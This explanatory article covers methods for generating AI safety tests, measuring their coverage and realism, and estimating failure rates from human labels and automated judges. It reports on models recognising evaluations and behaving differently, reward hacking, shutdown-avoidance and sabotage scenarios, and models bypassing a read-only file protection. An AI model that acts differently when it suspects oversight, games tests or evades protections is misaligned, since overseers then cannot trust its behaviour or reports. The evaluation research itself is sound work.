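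Translating policies into logic lets an evaluator trace each question back to a rule. An automated judge rated 92% of the translations correct. The logic also helps questions match the intended prohibition, though most still matched when Lu and colleagues left it out and gave the policies directly to a language model. The share that matched fell from 92.9% to 88.9%.

According to one judge, POLARIS drew 13,722 unsafe responses from Mistral-7B, compared with 2,850 for AirBench, the most successful existing test set. A larger set of questions will usually produce more failures, and the researchers matched the number of questions only for an automated red-teaming method, which found 84 failures in the same model. The size of that gap suggests POLARIS has a real advantage over the red-teaming method, but the comparison with AirBench is weak evidence of which questions are better.

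A test set derived from a policy also has the policy's gaps. If no clause mentions doses for children, POLARIS has no basis for generating questions about them.

NodeSyn, also known as NodeSynth, starts from a subject such as medical advice. A language model divides it into topics and subtopics, and experts check these. The experts disagreed about a third, more detailed level too often for manual checking to be practical at scale, so Rashid and colleagues trained a model to generate that level, using 2,576 examples written by experts. Reviewers judged 88% of this model's terms accurate, compared with 60% for the version without this training. A search then finds published sources on each topic, and another model extracts details such as the country and the social groups involved. The generator uses all of this to write the questions.

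The table gives the average failure rates for four models, which the study does not name.

| Source of the questions | Medical advice | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| A language model with a general request | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| NodeSyn, two levels of topics | 24.9% | 13.8% |
| NodeSyn, three levels of topics | 29.8% | 16.5% |

Two levels give most of the improvement over a general request. The third level adds about five percentage points for medical advice and three for self-harm. Both increases are statistically significant.

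More failures don't necessarily mean more serious ones. A separate safety classifier judged 56% of the three-level questions safe, compared with 14% of those written by people. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the classifier misses subtle risks. They may well be right, but some of the questions may be harmless. Also, medical advice counts as a failure if it lacks a disclaimer, and a model has less reason to include one when the question only indirectly concerns somebody's health.

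### Building scenarios around one behaviour

An evaluator who already knows what kind of failure to look for can generate test inputs from a description of it. Anthropic's Bloom, an open-source tool released in December 2025, takes a description of one behaviour and, if available, some example conversations. For the medicines assistant, the behaviour might be recommending a dose for a child without asking the child's weight.

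Bloom has four stages. In the understanding stage, a model expands the description into a detailed account of the behaviour and what would count as an instance of it. In the ideation stage, it invents situations likely to bring out the behaviour, and specifies the user, the setting and any tools. In the rollout stage, another model plays the user and simulates the tools while the model under test responds, so a test can run over many turns. Finally, a judge scores each conversation for how strongly the behaviour appears. The same description produces different scenarios on each run, so comparing results requires knowing the exact settings.

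Anthropic used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, with 100 conversations in each test set. To check that Bloom could detect misbehaviour, the developers instructed models to show ten quirks. Bloom distinguished nine of these models from the ordinary version. For the tenth, a manual check found that the ordinary model behaved similarly. On 40 conversations that people had also scored, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs. This is a small sample, and a judge can rank conversations correctly while putting the boundary between safe and unsafe in the wrong place.

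Bloom can produce many varied tests of a known concern, but it will not reveal concerns the evaluator has missed. Grids and policies are better suited to finding those, because they lead to tests in regions where nobody yet suspects a problem.

### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of cells with at least one test. ASTRAL scores 100% by design. POLARIS also covers 100% of its policy clauses, counting a clause as covered once the system has written one question that would violate it. These scores show that every cell or clause has a test, but give little indication of how thoroughly each was tested. Region B in the medicines example also counts as covered, although its four labels are compatible with a failure rate of 53%.

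Lu and colleagues also measured how much of ten existing test sets their generated questions covered. An existing question counted as covered if its embedding was close enough to that of some generated question. A coverage figure means little without the threshold for closeness. For SOS-Bench, a set of questions about dangerous scientific knowledge, coverage was 9% at the strictest of three thresholds, 54% at the middle one and 95% at the loosest.

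When there are too many cells to fill, the evaluator can cover combinations of a few features at a time. Suppose the medicines developer chooses five features with four values each, which gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. There are ten ways to choose two of the five features, and each choice has 16 pairs of values, so there are 160 pairs in all. Each test contains ten pairs, so 16 tests can include every pair if none appears twice. The following set does this.

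| | Infant | Child | Adult | Older adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol | 1 1 1 | 2 3 4 | 3 4 2 | 4 2 3 |
| Ibuprofen | 2 2 2 | 1 4 3 | 4 3 1 | 3 1 4 |
| Codeine | 3 3 3 | 4 1 2 | 1 2 4 | 2 4 1 |
| Antihistamine | 4 4 4 | 3 2 1 | 2 1 3 | 1 3 2 |

Each entry is one test. The first digit is the patient's other illness (none, asthma, kidney disease or liver disease), the second is the language (English, Spanish, French or Yoruba) and the third is the style (plain, misspelt, slang or role play). For example, the test for ibuprofen and infants is a misspelt Spanish question about an infant with asthma.

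Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous dose only when somebody asks in Yoruba about ibuprofen for an infant. The set includes a question in Spanish about ibuprofen for an infant, one in Yoruba about ibuprofen for a child, and one in Yoruba about an antihistamine for an infant, but none that combines Yoruba, ibuprofen and an infant. The 16 tests contain only 160 of the 640 possible triples (25%). Covering every triple would take at least 64 tests.

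The tests can miss even a failure that depends on only two values. Each pair appears in only one test, so if the assistant gets ibuprofen for infants wrong one time in ten, that test will miss the problem 90% of the time. One feature can also hide failures that depend on others. If the assistant refuses every role-play question, four of the 16 tests provide no information about doses, and 24 pairs that don't involve role play lose their only test. No selection from this table can find a failure that depends on something missing from it, such as the child's weight or a fifth medicine.

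*RACC*, first called RACA, measures coverage inside the model. The evaluator runs a small calibration set of harmful prompts through the model and records its hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing them. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which these numbers vary most, and the method treats each direction as a safety concept. For a new prompt $x$ with hidden state $h(x)$, the activation of concept $j$ is

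$$f_j(x) = v_j^{\top}\,(h(x) - \mu_0)$$

where $v_j$ is the direction and $\mu_0$ is the average hidden state of the calibration prompts. Six measures then summarise how well a test set covers the concepts, separately and in combination.

The score should rise when the test set gains an effective attack, but not when it gains a paraphrase or a harmless question. The scores behaved this way in the study's experiments, while older measures based on individual neurons did not. The method needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have for commercial models. It may also have no separate direction for a type of harm missing from the calibration prompts.

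A more basic problem for the medicines assistant is that RACC is designed to give no credit for innocent questions, and most parents who receive a dangerous dose will have asked one.

### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

The best evidence comes from the STELLAR-D study, which ran six methods for two hours each on the same six models. The table shows the averages. The "4-wise" method is designed to include every combination of values of any four features.

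| Method | Failures found | Failure types covered |
|---|---|---|
| STELLAR | 207 | 50% |
| STELLAR-DS | 120 | 58% |
| STELLAR-D | 115 | 60% |
| 4-wise | 83 | 61% |
| ASTRAL | 82 | 48% |
| Random choice | 77 | 65% |

ASTRAL and the 4-wise method, which systematically cover the grid, found only slightly more failures than random choice. The original STELLAR study had a similar result, with ASTRAL ahead of both alternatives on only two of six models. One likely reason is that a run included about 900 tests, enough for random choice to reach nearly every pair of values several times, which leaves little for a systematic method to add.

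Coverage should matter more when there are many features. In a test of an open-source car-control assistant with 18 features, the 4-wise method found an average of 57 failures, compared with 25 for random choice. But on BMW's own version of the assistant, the 4-wise method found 138 and random choice found 144, roughly the same number, so the advantage seems to depend on the system.

To measure the variety of failures, the researchers pooled the failures from all methods and grouped them by the embeddings of the question and the answer, counting each group as one type. They then took equal-sized random samples of each method's failures and counted the types in each sample. On the safety tests, random choice produced the most types and STELLAR the second fewest.

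The comparison shows that each additional failure from STELLAR is more likely to be a repeat than one from random choice. It does not show that random choice found more types in total, because the samples were equal in size and so left out most of the failures that STELLAR found. STELLAR's full set may well include more types than the 77 failures from random choice. The groups are also only approximate, since two answers can have similar wording but different causes.

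A method that covers more inputs can even find less varied failures. On the open-source car-control assistant, the 4-wise method found more than twice as many failures as random choice, but in samples of equal size, its failures covered only 28% of the failure types, compared with 54% for random choice.

The choice of method depends on what the evaluator wants. STELLAR suits a developer who wants many examples of a weakness, perhaps to train it away. To find out what kinds of weakness exist, a developer could start with random choice, the simplest method, and add a diversity-guided search if failures are rare. None of these methods will necessarily produce many tests in a particular small region, so a developer who cares about Yoruba, for example, should fix the language in advance and vary the other features.

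### From failures on generated tests to a failure rate

The failure rate on generated tests depends on how many tests the evaluator gives each cell, as ASTRAL's results for GPT-3.5 show. In the version without web search, the judge found failures in 271 of 1,260 tests, or 21.5%. Role play made up a sixth of the tests and had a failure rate of 73% (153 of 210), compared with 11% for the other 1,050. With the same failure rates in each group, the overall rate would be about 12% if role play made up 1% of requests in the target distribution, and 42% if it made up half.

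Reweighting the cells in this way is necessary, but the prompts within each cell also have to resemble those that real users would write. ASTRAL's generator imitated prompts that had made GPT-3.5 fail, so its role-play prompts are probably more effective than most. The grid also contains only harmful requests, so no choice of weights can turn its results into a failure rate for ordinary traffic, which is mostly harmless. The model may also recognise generated questions as tests and behave differently.

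STELLAR searches for failures by choosing tests similar to ones that have already produced bad answers. It reached a failure rate of 27% on GPT-5-Chat and 80% on Mistral 7B, but a better search would have given higher rates for the same models. The tests are also not independent, so the confidence intervals from the first section do not apply.

An evaluator who wants a failure rate should therefore separate the search for failures from the measurement. After the search, the evaluator can keep the generator's instructions unchanged, choose cells at random with known probabilities, and ignore the verdicts until all the tests are complete. Reweighting the results to match real traffic then gives a failure rate for the kind of questions the generator writes. How well this rate applies to real users depends on how similar their questions are to the generated ones, which the developer can check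 by comparing generated and recorded questions from the same cell. The developer has plenty of recorded English questions about paracetamol for this comparison. Its five Yoruba conversations might reveal an obvious mismatch, but they could not establish that the generated questions are representative.

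## How generated tests differ from real use

If the medicines developer generates 1,000 questions about children's doses, the test may differ from real use in three ways. The mix of questions may be wrong. For example, a quarter might be about codeine, which parents rarely ask about. The questions may also look artificial, giving the child's age, weight and symptoms in full sentences, when a worried parent would type a few words and leave out the weight. Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and answer more carefully than it would answer a parent.

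Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. Reweighting the questions to match real traffic corrects their mix but not their wording. Making them sound like a parent's questions does not change how many concern codeine. Even real messages can make a model suspect it is being tested. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave two Claude models harmful requests from real WildChat conversations. In about 1% of cases, the models' reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test.

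### Comparing a generated conversation with a real one

Kissane and colleagues measure realism by having a judge model read two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and rank them by how realistic they are. They repeat this for the same test transcript $e$ and each of $N$ real transcripts $d_1, \ldots, d_N$. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge ranks the test as more realistic:

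$$W(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge ranks } e \text{ above } d_i]$$

If the tests came from the same distribution as the real transcripts, their average win rate would be 50%. A lower win rate means the judge can find some difference, but this may only be a difference in subject. When the researchers compared real transcripts with each other, those with harmful requests had lower win rates than ordinary coding sessions. A generated conversation about an overdose should therefore be compared with real conversations about overdoses.

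A simpler method is to have the judge rate one transcript at a time from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests, and its ratings clustered around a few values. The win rate varied more smoothly, which makes it easier to see whether a change to the tests has helped.

### Measuring whether a model notices the test

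Researchers measure evaluation awareness either by asking a model to classify transcripts as tests or real use, or by scanning the tested model's reasoning for stated suspicion. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats stated suspicion as a lower bound on awareness, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The ability to identify tests when asked is probably closer to an upper bound, since a model may never consider the question unprompted.

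Williams and colleagues took both measurements on GPT-5.2 and also counted how often it reasoned about the process overseeing it, which they call metagaming. They compared real and replayed ChatGPT conversations with traditional tests. Some tests measured abilities such as competition mathematics and software repair, and others were alignment tests, which look for scheming or reward hacking (cheating to get a good score). Separate runs of GPT-5.2 classified the transcripts.

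| | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Stated suspicion of an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

All three rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations, so the classifier labelled at most about 14% of the replays as tests.

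The classifier relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved users who were testing the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. This suggests it was partly classifying by type of task, since a competition problem looks like a test even when a student pastes it into ChatGPT. The figures near 100% therefore reflect the mix of tasks as well as the realism of each case, and GPT-5.2 might be much less accurate on a carefully written question about a child's dose.

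The replays had the advantage that GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas in a forecast the new model has to continue an older model's. Continuing another model's conversations does not seem to have made GPT-5.4 much more likely to mention being in an evaluation. The replay of GPT-5.2's traffic predicted that GPT-5.4 would do so in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the observed figure was 2.2.

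### Cues from the task and from the setting

A model can recognise a test from the task it is given or from the way its surroundings are simulated. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute separated these two kinds of cue in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They used Petri, in which a model called the auditor plays the user and makes up the results of any tools, and another model then judges the transcript. They built a version of Petri that closely imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

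To separate the effect of the setting from that of the task, the researchers took real Claude Code sessions from the Institute's own work, had a model summarise each task, and had the auditor stage the same tasks. They then showed three Claude models pairs of real and staged sessions and asked which was the test. The best, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and the other two did worse than chance. But when the auditor staged opportunities to sabotage AI safety research, all three models could tell those sessions from ordinary use, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes.

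Sonnet 4.5 also suggested, unprompted, that it might be being tested in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering and in 26.5% when it did not. Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% and 12.7% of cases, respectively. GPT-5 never did, but the Institute could not read its reasoning.

Souly and colleagues argue that cues from the task may do little harm if the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. This argument is reasonable for the medicines assistant, since parents do ask about overdoses. It is weaker for tests of sabotage inside an AI company, where models may rarely or never have faced the situations in the test.

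### Making audits more realistic

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two measures that remove cues from the setting while keeping the task. The first is a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's messages before the tested model sees it and requests a rewrite if the message is implausible. For the second, the developers revised the written scenarios that guide the auditor by adding specific names and places, removing wording that implied a lack of oversight, and making opportunities to misbehave less obvious.

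On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced stated suspicion by a median of 37.2%, the revised scenarios alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions in the measure the developers had used to guide their changes. They expected unstated suspicion to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real material, including codebases, tool definitions and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). They tried this on five reward-hacking scenarios in which the user wants a bug fixed and forbids any change to the tests, but one test is impossible to pass honestly. Across 50 audits, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge cited transcripts for being "too clean" much less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had to keep track of a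 more complicated codebase. The real transcripts in this comparison were 25 sessions from one researcher's use of Claude Code.

Real material helped much less when the task itself looked suspicious. In one scenario, the tested model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. The win rate stayed near zero even with real material. A more detailed and plausible version of the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding real material to that version raised it only to 19.3%.

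More realistic user messages didn't help much either. In audits of sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real WildChat messages as examples and saw no substantial gain. In a companion experiment, a tool for writing realistic messages made the first message harder to distinguish from a real one, but not the conversation as a whole. The judge still detected harmful subjects and stories that unfolded too neatly. For the medicines assistant, adding spelling mistakes would probably not be enough if the simulated parent then revealed each symptom at a convenient moment.

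Ahlqvist and colleagues tried using more computation to write each of the auditor's messages, a method they call critique refinement. The auditor drafts four versions of a message, and a copy of the tested model criticises each one. The auditor then revises each draft, and the copy picks whichever looks more like real use, the draft or its revision. After two rounds, the four remaining versions are compared in pairs, and the winner goes to the tested model.

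A deployment scaffold called DISH runs the tested model inside real coding-agent software, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, so the model receives the product's own system prompt and tool definitions. The table gives the win rates for each method, with a copy of the tested model as the judge.

| Tested model | Critique refinement, 149 scenarios | Deployment scaffold, 24 coding scenarios |
|---|---|---|
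| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

The scaffold's improvements were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining the scaffold with a version of critique refinement gave the highest win rate on the coding scenarios for every model, but for GPT-5.5 that rate was only 9%.

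High-stakes tasks do not fully explain these low figures. Ahlqvist and colleagues had Petri recreate 50 real Claude Code sessions from the user's first message, so that both versions had the same task. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone reached 20%. The UK AI Security Institute had found staged sessions nearly indistinguishable from real ones, but it used older models as judges and a different simulator, so that result may not hold for current models.

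Critique refinement can also make a test drift from its scenario. GPT-5.5's audits fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a 0-to-1 score of how closely they followed their scenarios. Win rates also improved among the audits that kept to their scenarios, so the drift does not explain the whole gain.

### Continuing real sessions

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) starts from a real session instead of imitating one. A model chooses where to cut a public coding session. The auditor then plays the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges, steering the tested model towards a chosen situation, such as finding a colleague's password. Judges assess only what the tested model does after the cut. Unlike a replay, a continuation audit can add a situation the original user never met.

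Lim and Neo ran 900 audits, combining 100 sessions with three situations and three models. To measure realism, they took the 90 audits that continued ten of the sessions and compared each with 30 other real sessions. These continuations had a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the sessions they came from and 29% for audits of the same situations that Petri built from scratch. No model stated outright that it was in a test, but the model seemed unsure whether it was in 5 of the 900 audits, compared with 1 of the 100 original sessions.

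Some of that 42% comes from the real part of the transcript. The judge read the original opening together with the continuation, and differences between sessions explained 92% of the variation in win rates. A mostly real transcript could score well even if its last exchanges were less convincing. The openings also came from Claude, while the tested models came from other companies and might have noticed that they had not written the earlier replies. Lim and Neo did not measure this.

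A realistic test can still be unclear about what counts as a failure. In one of the three situations, the model has to edit a file that turns out to be read-only. The models bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did it, and Kimi K3 did it in 13 sessions. In many of the original cases, the models may have been trying to repair what looked like a broken setting.

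### Whether greater realism changes the failure rate

If models behave better when they suspect a test, more realistic tests should reveal more failures, but the results so far don't consistently show this. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the audits became more realistic. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more often, but the uncertainty was large.

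Anthropic found that the Petri 2.0 measures left most models' rates of misbehaviour broadly unchanged, but several models took drastic, unrequested action less often. The transcripts suggested that some models had missed the opportunities to do so, which now came later and among more mundane material. In those cases, the lower rate reflects a weaker test and is little evidence about the model.

Critique refinement raised the scores for concerning behaviour on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowered them on GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that refinement made the audits less blunt and more gradual for all four models. In the refined audits, Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that was part of routine work. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour in ordinary audits was drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, and the refined audits no longer created the situations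 that prompted those steps.

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop in scores, which ran from 1 to 10. It compared reward-hacking audits with and without a real codebase for the auditor to draw on, using two auditors and two tested models, with 20 audits for each combination. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, the codebase reduced the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 when the tested model was also Grok 4.5, and from 3.9 to 1.8 when it was DeepSeek V4 Flash. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, scores were already below 2 without the codebase, so they had little room to fall.

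The drop is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding of no significant change, so Slater and colleagues repeated the experiment with Kissane and colleagues' scenarios and codebases. Scores again fell clearly in three of the four combinations. When they used the earlier study's yes-or-no grading, the results were in the same direction but not significant. The original study may therefore have missed a similar effect because its scale was coarser, although the two studies also used different models.

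Slater and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in scores. The tested model may take a task more seriously in a realistic codebase, whereas shortcuts may seem more acceptable on a toy problem. If so, artificial tests overstate reward hacking. Alternatively, the codebase may restrict the auditor to scenarios that are less likely to elicit reward hacking. Realism ratings rose in the two combinations where scores fell, which fits either explanation.

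Their scores also depended heavily on the auditor. When they gave it records of how the tested model had behaved on a related benchmark, scores rose in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1, with little change in realism. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the paper describing that benchmark produced most of the same increase. An auditor with a better idea of how to provoke cheating can evidently raise the score by several points, so a codebase that limits the auditor's options could plausibly lower it by a similar amount.

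To isolate the effect of realism, an evaluator would have to keep the request and the temptation the same. The medicines developer could take recorded questions about children's doses, have the generator restate each one with the same facts, and compare the failure rates. A difference would show that the wording matters, but the developer still wouldn't know whether the model had recognised the generated questions as tests or had just understood them more easily.

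### Cues that a realism judge misses

A win rate of 50% shows that one judge could not find a difference, and judges vary widely. In a separate experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, ordinary Petri audits had a win rate of 66% when Haiku 4.5, a small model, was both the tested model and the judge, and 3% when Opus 4.7 was both. Kissane and colleagues found that win rates depended heavily on the judge and little on the tested model. A developer who used a small model as the judge could conclude that the tests were realistic when the tested model would easily recognise them as tests.

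Using a copy of the tested model as the judge reduces this problem. But in critique refinement, the copy also chooses the auditor's messages, so part of the gain may come from fitting the messages to that model's stated preferences. A model could also mislead the evaluator about which messages look real. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this in the models' reasoning but did not investigate further.

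Even an honest copy's answers do not directly show how the tested model responds to a test. The copy is asked to compare two finished transcripts, while the tested model sees one conversation as it unfolds and may react to cues that it would never mention. Stated suspicion is not a reliable measure either. GPT-5.5 rarely voiced any in ordinary Petri audits, yet it identified the audit in about 99% of comparisons when asked. Its full reasoning was not always visible, so even the low rate of stated suspicion is uncertain.

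## Estimating a failure rate from few human labels and many automated verdicts

Once a model has answered the recorded or generated inputs, the evaluator can run a judge on every response but can get human verdicts on only a few. In the invented example, the judge flags 8% of the 100,000 responses, while the pharmacists found 24 of their 400 unsafe, or 6%. The pharmacists' figure is unbiased, but 400 responses are too few to make it precise, so several methods combine it with the judge's precise but biased figure. These methods differ mainly in what they assume about the judge's mistakes.

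### Measuring the judge's bias

Of the 400 labelled responses, the judge flags 36 (9%) as unsafe when only 24 (6%) are, so it overstates the failure rate by 3 percentage points. If it overstates the rate by the same amount across the whole pool, the true rate there is 8% − 3% = 5%.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Let $s = 1$ when a human finds a response unsafe and $\tilde{s} = 1$ when the judge flags it. With $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled responses, the estimated failure rate is

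$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

The first term is the judge's mean on the unlabelled responses. The second is the mean difference between the human and the judge on the labelled ones. (The example uses the judge's mean over the whole pool, which makes almost no difference when so few responses have labels.)

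If the evaluator picks the labelled responses at random, the judge's expected verdict is the same in both groups and cancels out:

$$E[\hat\theta] = E[\tilde{s}] + E[s] - E[\tilde{s}] = E[s]$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased even with a useless judge. A judge that flagged everything would give a failure rate of 100% for the pool and overstate the labelled rate by 94 points. Subtracting those 94 points would leave the pharmacists' 6%.

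What a bad judge costs is precision. The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s - \tilde{s})}{n}$$

With 100,000 verdicts, the first term is negligible. The second term depends on the disagreements in the labelled sample, where the judge missed 4 unsafe responses and flagged 16 safe ones. The two terms together give a standard error of 1.11 percentage points, compared with 1.19 for the pharmacists' labels alone, so adding the judge's verdicts makes the estimate only slightly more precise.

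According to Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, the labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same population, and the judge must be able to assess every case. The judge's developers must also not have trained it on the labels used to correct it. If the team revised the judge's instructions to make its verdicts match the 400 labels, the judge would look more accurate on those responses than on the rest. Song and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a model that predicts house prices from satellite images. When they reused its training data for the correction, the confidence intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often.

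The standard error can also be misleading when the judge appears perfect. If the judge agreed with the pharmacists on all 400 responses, the formula would give a standard error close to zero. By the rule of three, the judge could still be wrong on up to 0.75% of responses, which matters a great deal if the failure rate is around 1%.

### Choosing how much weight to give the judge

The judge flagged 9% of the labelled responses but only 8% of the pool. The random sample therefore happened to include slightly too many flagged responses, and so probably slightly too many unsafe ones. A tuned version of the method, known as PPI++, adjusts the pharmacists' figure by a multiple $\lambda$ of this difference:

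$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{s} + \lambda\,(\tilde{p}_{\text{pool}} - \tilde{p}_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the share of labelled responses that are unsafe, and the two values of $\tilde{p}$ are the judge's flag rates. Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the untuned estimate. The variance is smallest at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, \tilde{s})}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s})}$$

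In the example, 20 of the 36 flagged responses are unsafe (56%), compared with 4 of the 364 unflagged ones (1%). Each extra flag in the sample therefore predicts a little over half an extra failure, and $\lambda^*$ is about 0.54. The tuned estimate is 6% − 0.54 × 1% = 5.5%, with a standard error of 0.90 points. The 95% interval shrinks from about ±2.3 points with labels alone to ±1.8.

With the best $\lambda$, the variance is never larger than with labels alone. The untuned version can have a larger variance, because it helps only when the failure rate is more than 50 percentage points higher among flagged responses than among unflagged ones. The judge in the example barely meets this condition. If it had flagged 20 safe responses instead of 16, the untuned standard error would have been 1.21 points, which is worse than not using the judge. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate $\lambda$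 from the same few labels, so the guarantees for the tuned version hold only approximately in small samples.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, measure the gain by how many times more labels the evaluator would need to get the same precision without the judge. However large the pool, this factor cannot exceed

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and automated verdicts. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.66 and the limit is 1.76, so the 400 labels do the work of about 700. Almost all of that gain is available from a much smaller pool. With 1,000 automated verdicts the standard error would be 0.99 points, with 10,000 it would be 0.91, and beyond 100,000 it would stay at 0.90. Doubling the labels to 800 would reduce it to 0.64.

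The unlabelled responses therefore help, but they cannot replace labels, which is especially clear in small regions. If the same factor applied to region B (questions about medicines in pregnancy), its four labels would be as informative as about seven. Seven safe responses in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 35%.

### Working from the judge's error rates

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their usual correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, starts from two error rates. In the example, the judge's true-positive rate $t$ is 20/24, or 83.3%, and its false-positive rate $f$ is 16/376, or 4.3%. If the failure rate is $\theta$, the judge should flag a share $p$ of the pool, made up of correct flags and false alarms:

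$$p = \theta t + (1-\theta) f \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

With $p = 8\%$, this gives a failure rate of 4.7%. The denominator, Youden's $J$, measures how well the judge separates unsafe responses from safe ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that flags both kinds equally often, and 0.79 here.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this correction has the same form as the tuned one, with $\lambda = 1/J$. The estimates for the example therefore differ only in how much they adjust the pharmacists' 6%.

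| Method | $\lambda$ | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 6.0% | 1.19 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.54 | 5.5% | 0.90 |
| Untuned prediction-powered inference | 1 | 5.0% | 1.11 |
| Error-rate correction | 1.26 | 4.7% | 1.37 |

The error-rate correction is less precise than the labels alone, because the evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from those labels. If the evaluator knew both rates exactly, the standard error would be only 0.11 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which applies to the 94% of responses that are safe. The formula gives a negative failure rate if the flag rate is low enough.

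Prediction-powered inference needs labelled cases that resemble the pool, including in their share of failures. The error-rate correction is attractive because it assumes only label shift for the judge's flag, meaning that the share of failures can differ between the labelled cases and the pool as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. A developer could therefore use known failures from earlier tests to improve the estimate of $t$, provided that the judge detects them at the same rate as failures in the pool.

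*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the two error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. If the limit is 10%, the judge would flag 12.2% of responses from a model exactly at the limit. To allow for uncertainty in the error rates, the test passes a model only if the judge flags less than 10.2% of its responses. The medicines assistant passes because the judge flagged 8% of its responses.

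The study also shows that $J^2$ has to exceed a threshold for this test to be more likely than a test on the labels alone to pass a model that really is below the limit. The threshold depends on the limit, the true failure rate and the judge's error rates. For the medicines assistant, with a true failure rate of 6%, $J^2$ is 0.63 and the threshold is 1.03, so the developer would do better to use the test on the labels alone.

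Feng and colleagues tested their method on two toxicity classifiers, using comments from the Jigsaw and Hate Speech datasets, and on the safety of responses by Alpaca-7B, an older chat model. With accurate judges, the method could do considerably better than the labels alone, though prediction-powered inference usually did better still. The published guarantee against passing an unsafe model includes error terms that shrink as the number of labelled failures grows, so with only 24 labelled failures the nominal 5% risk is approximate.

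A compromise is to limit the range of the estimated error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that make all the human and automated verdicts most likely. They keep each error rate within a 75% credible interval calculated from the human labels. For the example's true-positive rate, that interval runs from about 72% to 89%. The restriction can introduce bias, but it reduces variance. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of competing methods that did not divide the data. Estimating separate error rates according to the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

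### Reusing error rates on another model

Prediction-powered inference needs new labels whenever the developer replaces the model behind the assistant. The error-rate correction seems not to need them, because the developer could apply the judge's known error rates to the new model's responses.

Reusing the old error rates works only if the new model's failures are as easy to detect as the old model's. Suppose the judge again flags 8% of all responses and 4.3% of the safe ones, but now catches only 60% of the unsafe ones because the new model sounds more authoritative. The old error rates still give an estimated failure rate of 4.7%, while the true rate is 6.7%.

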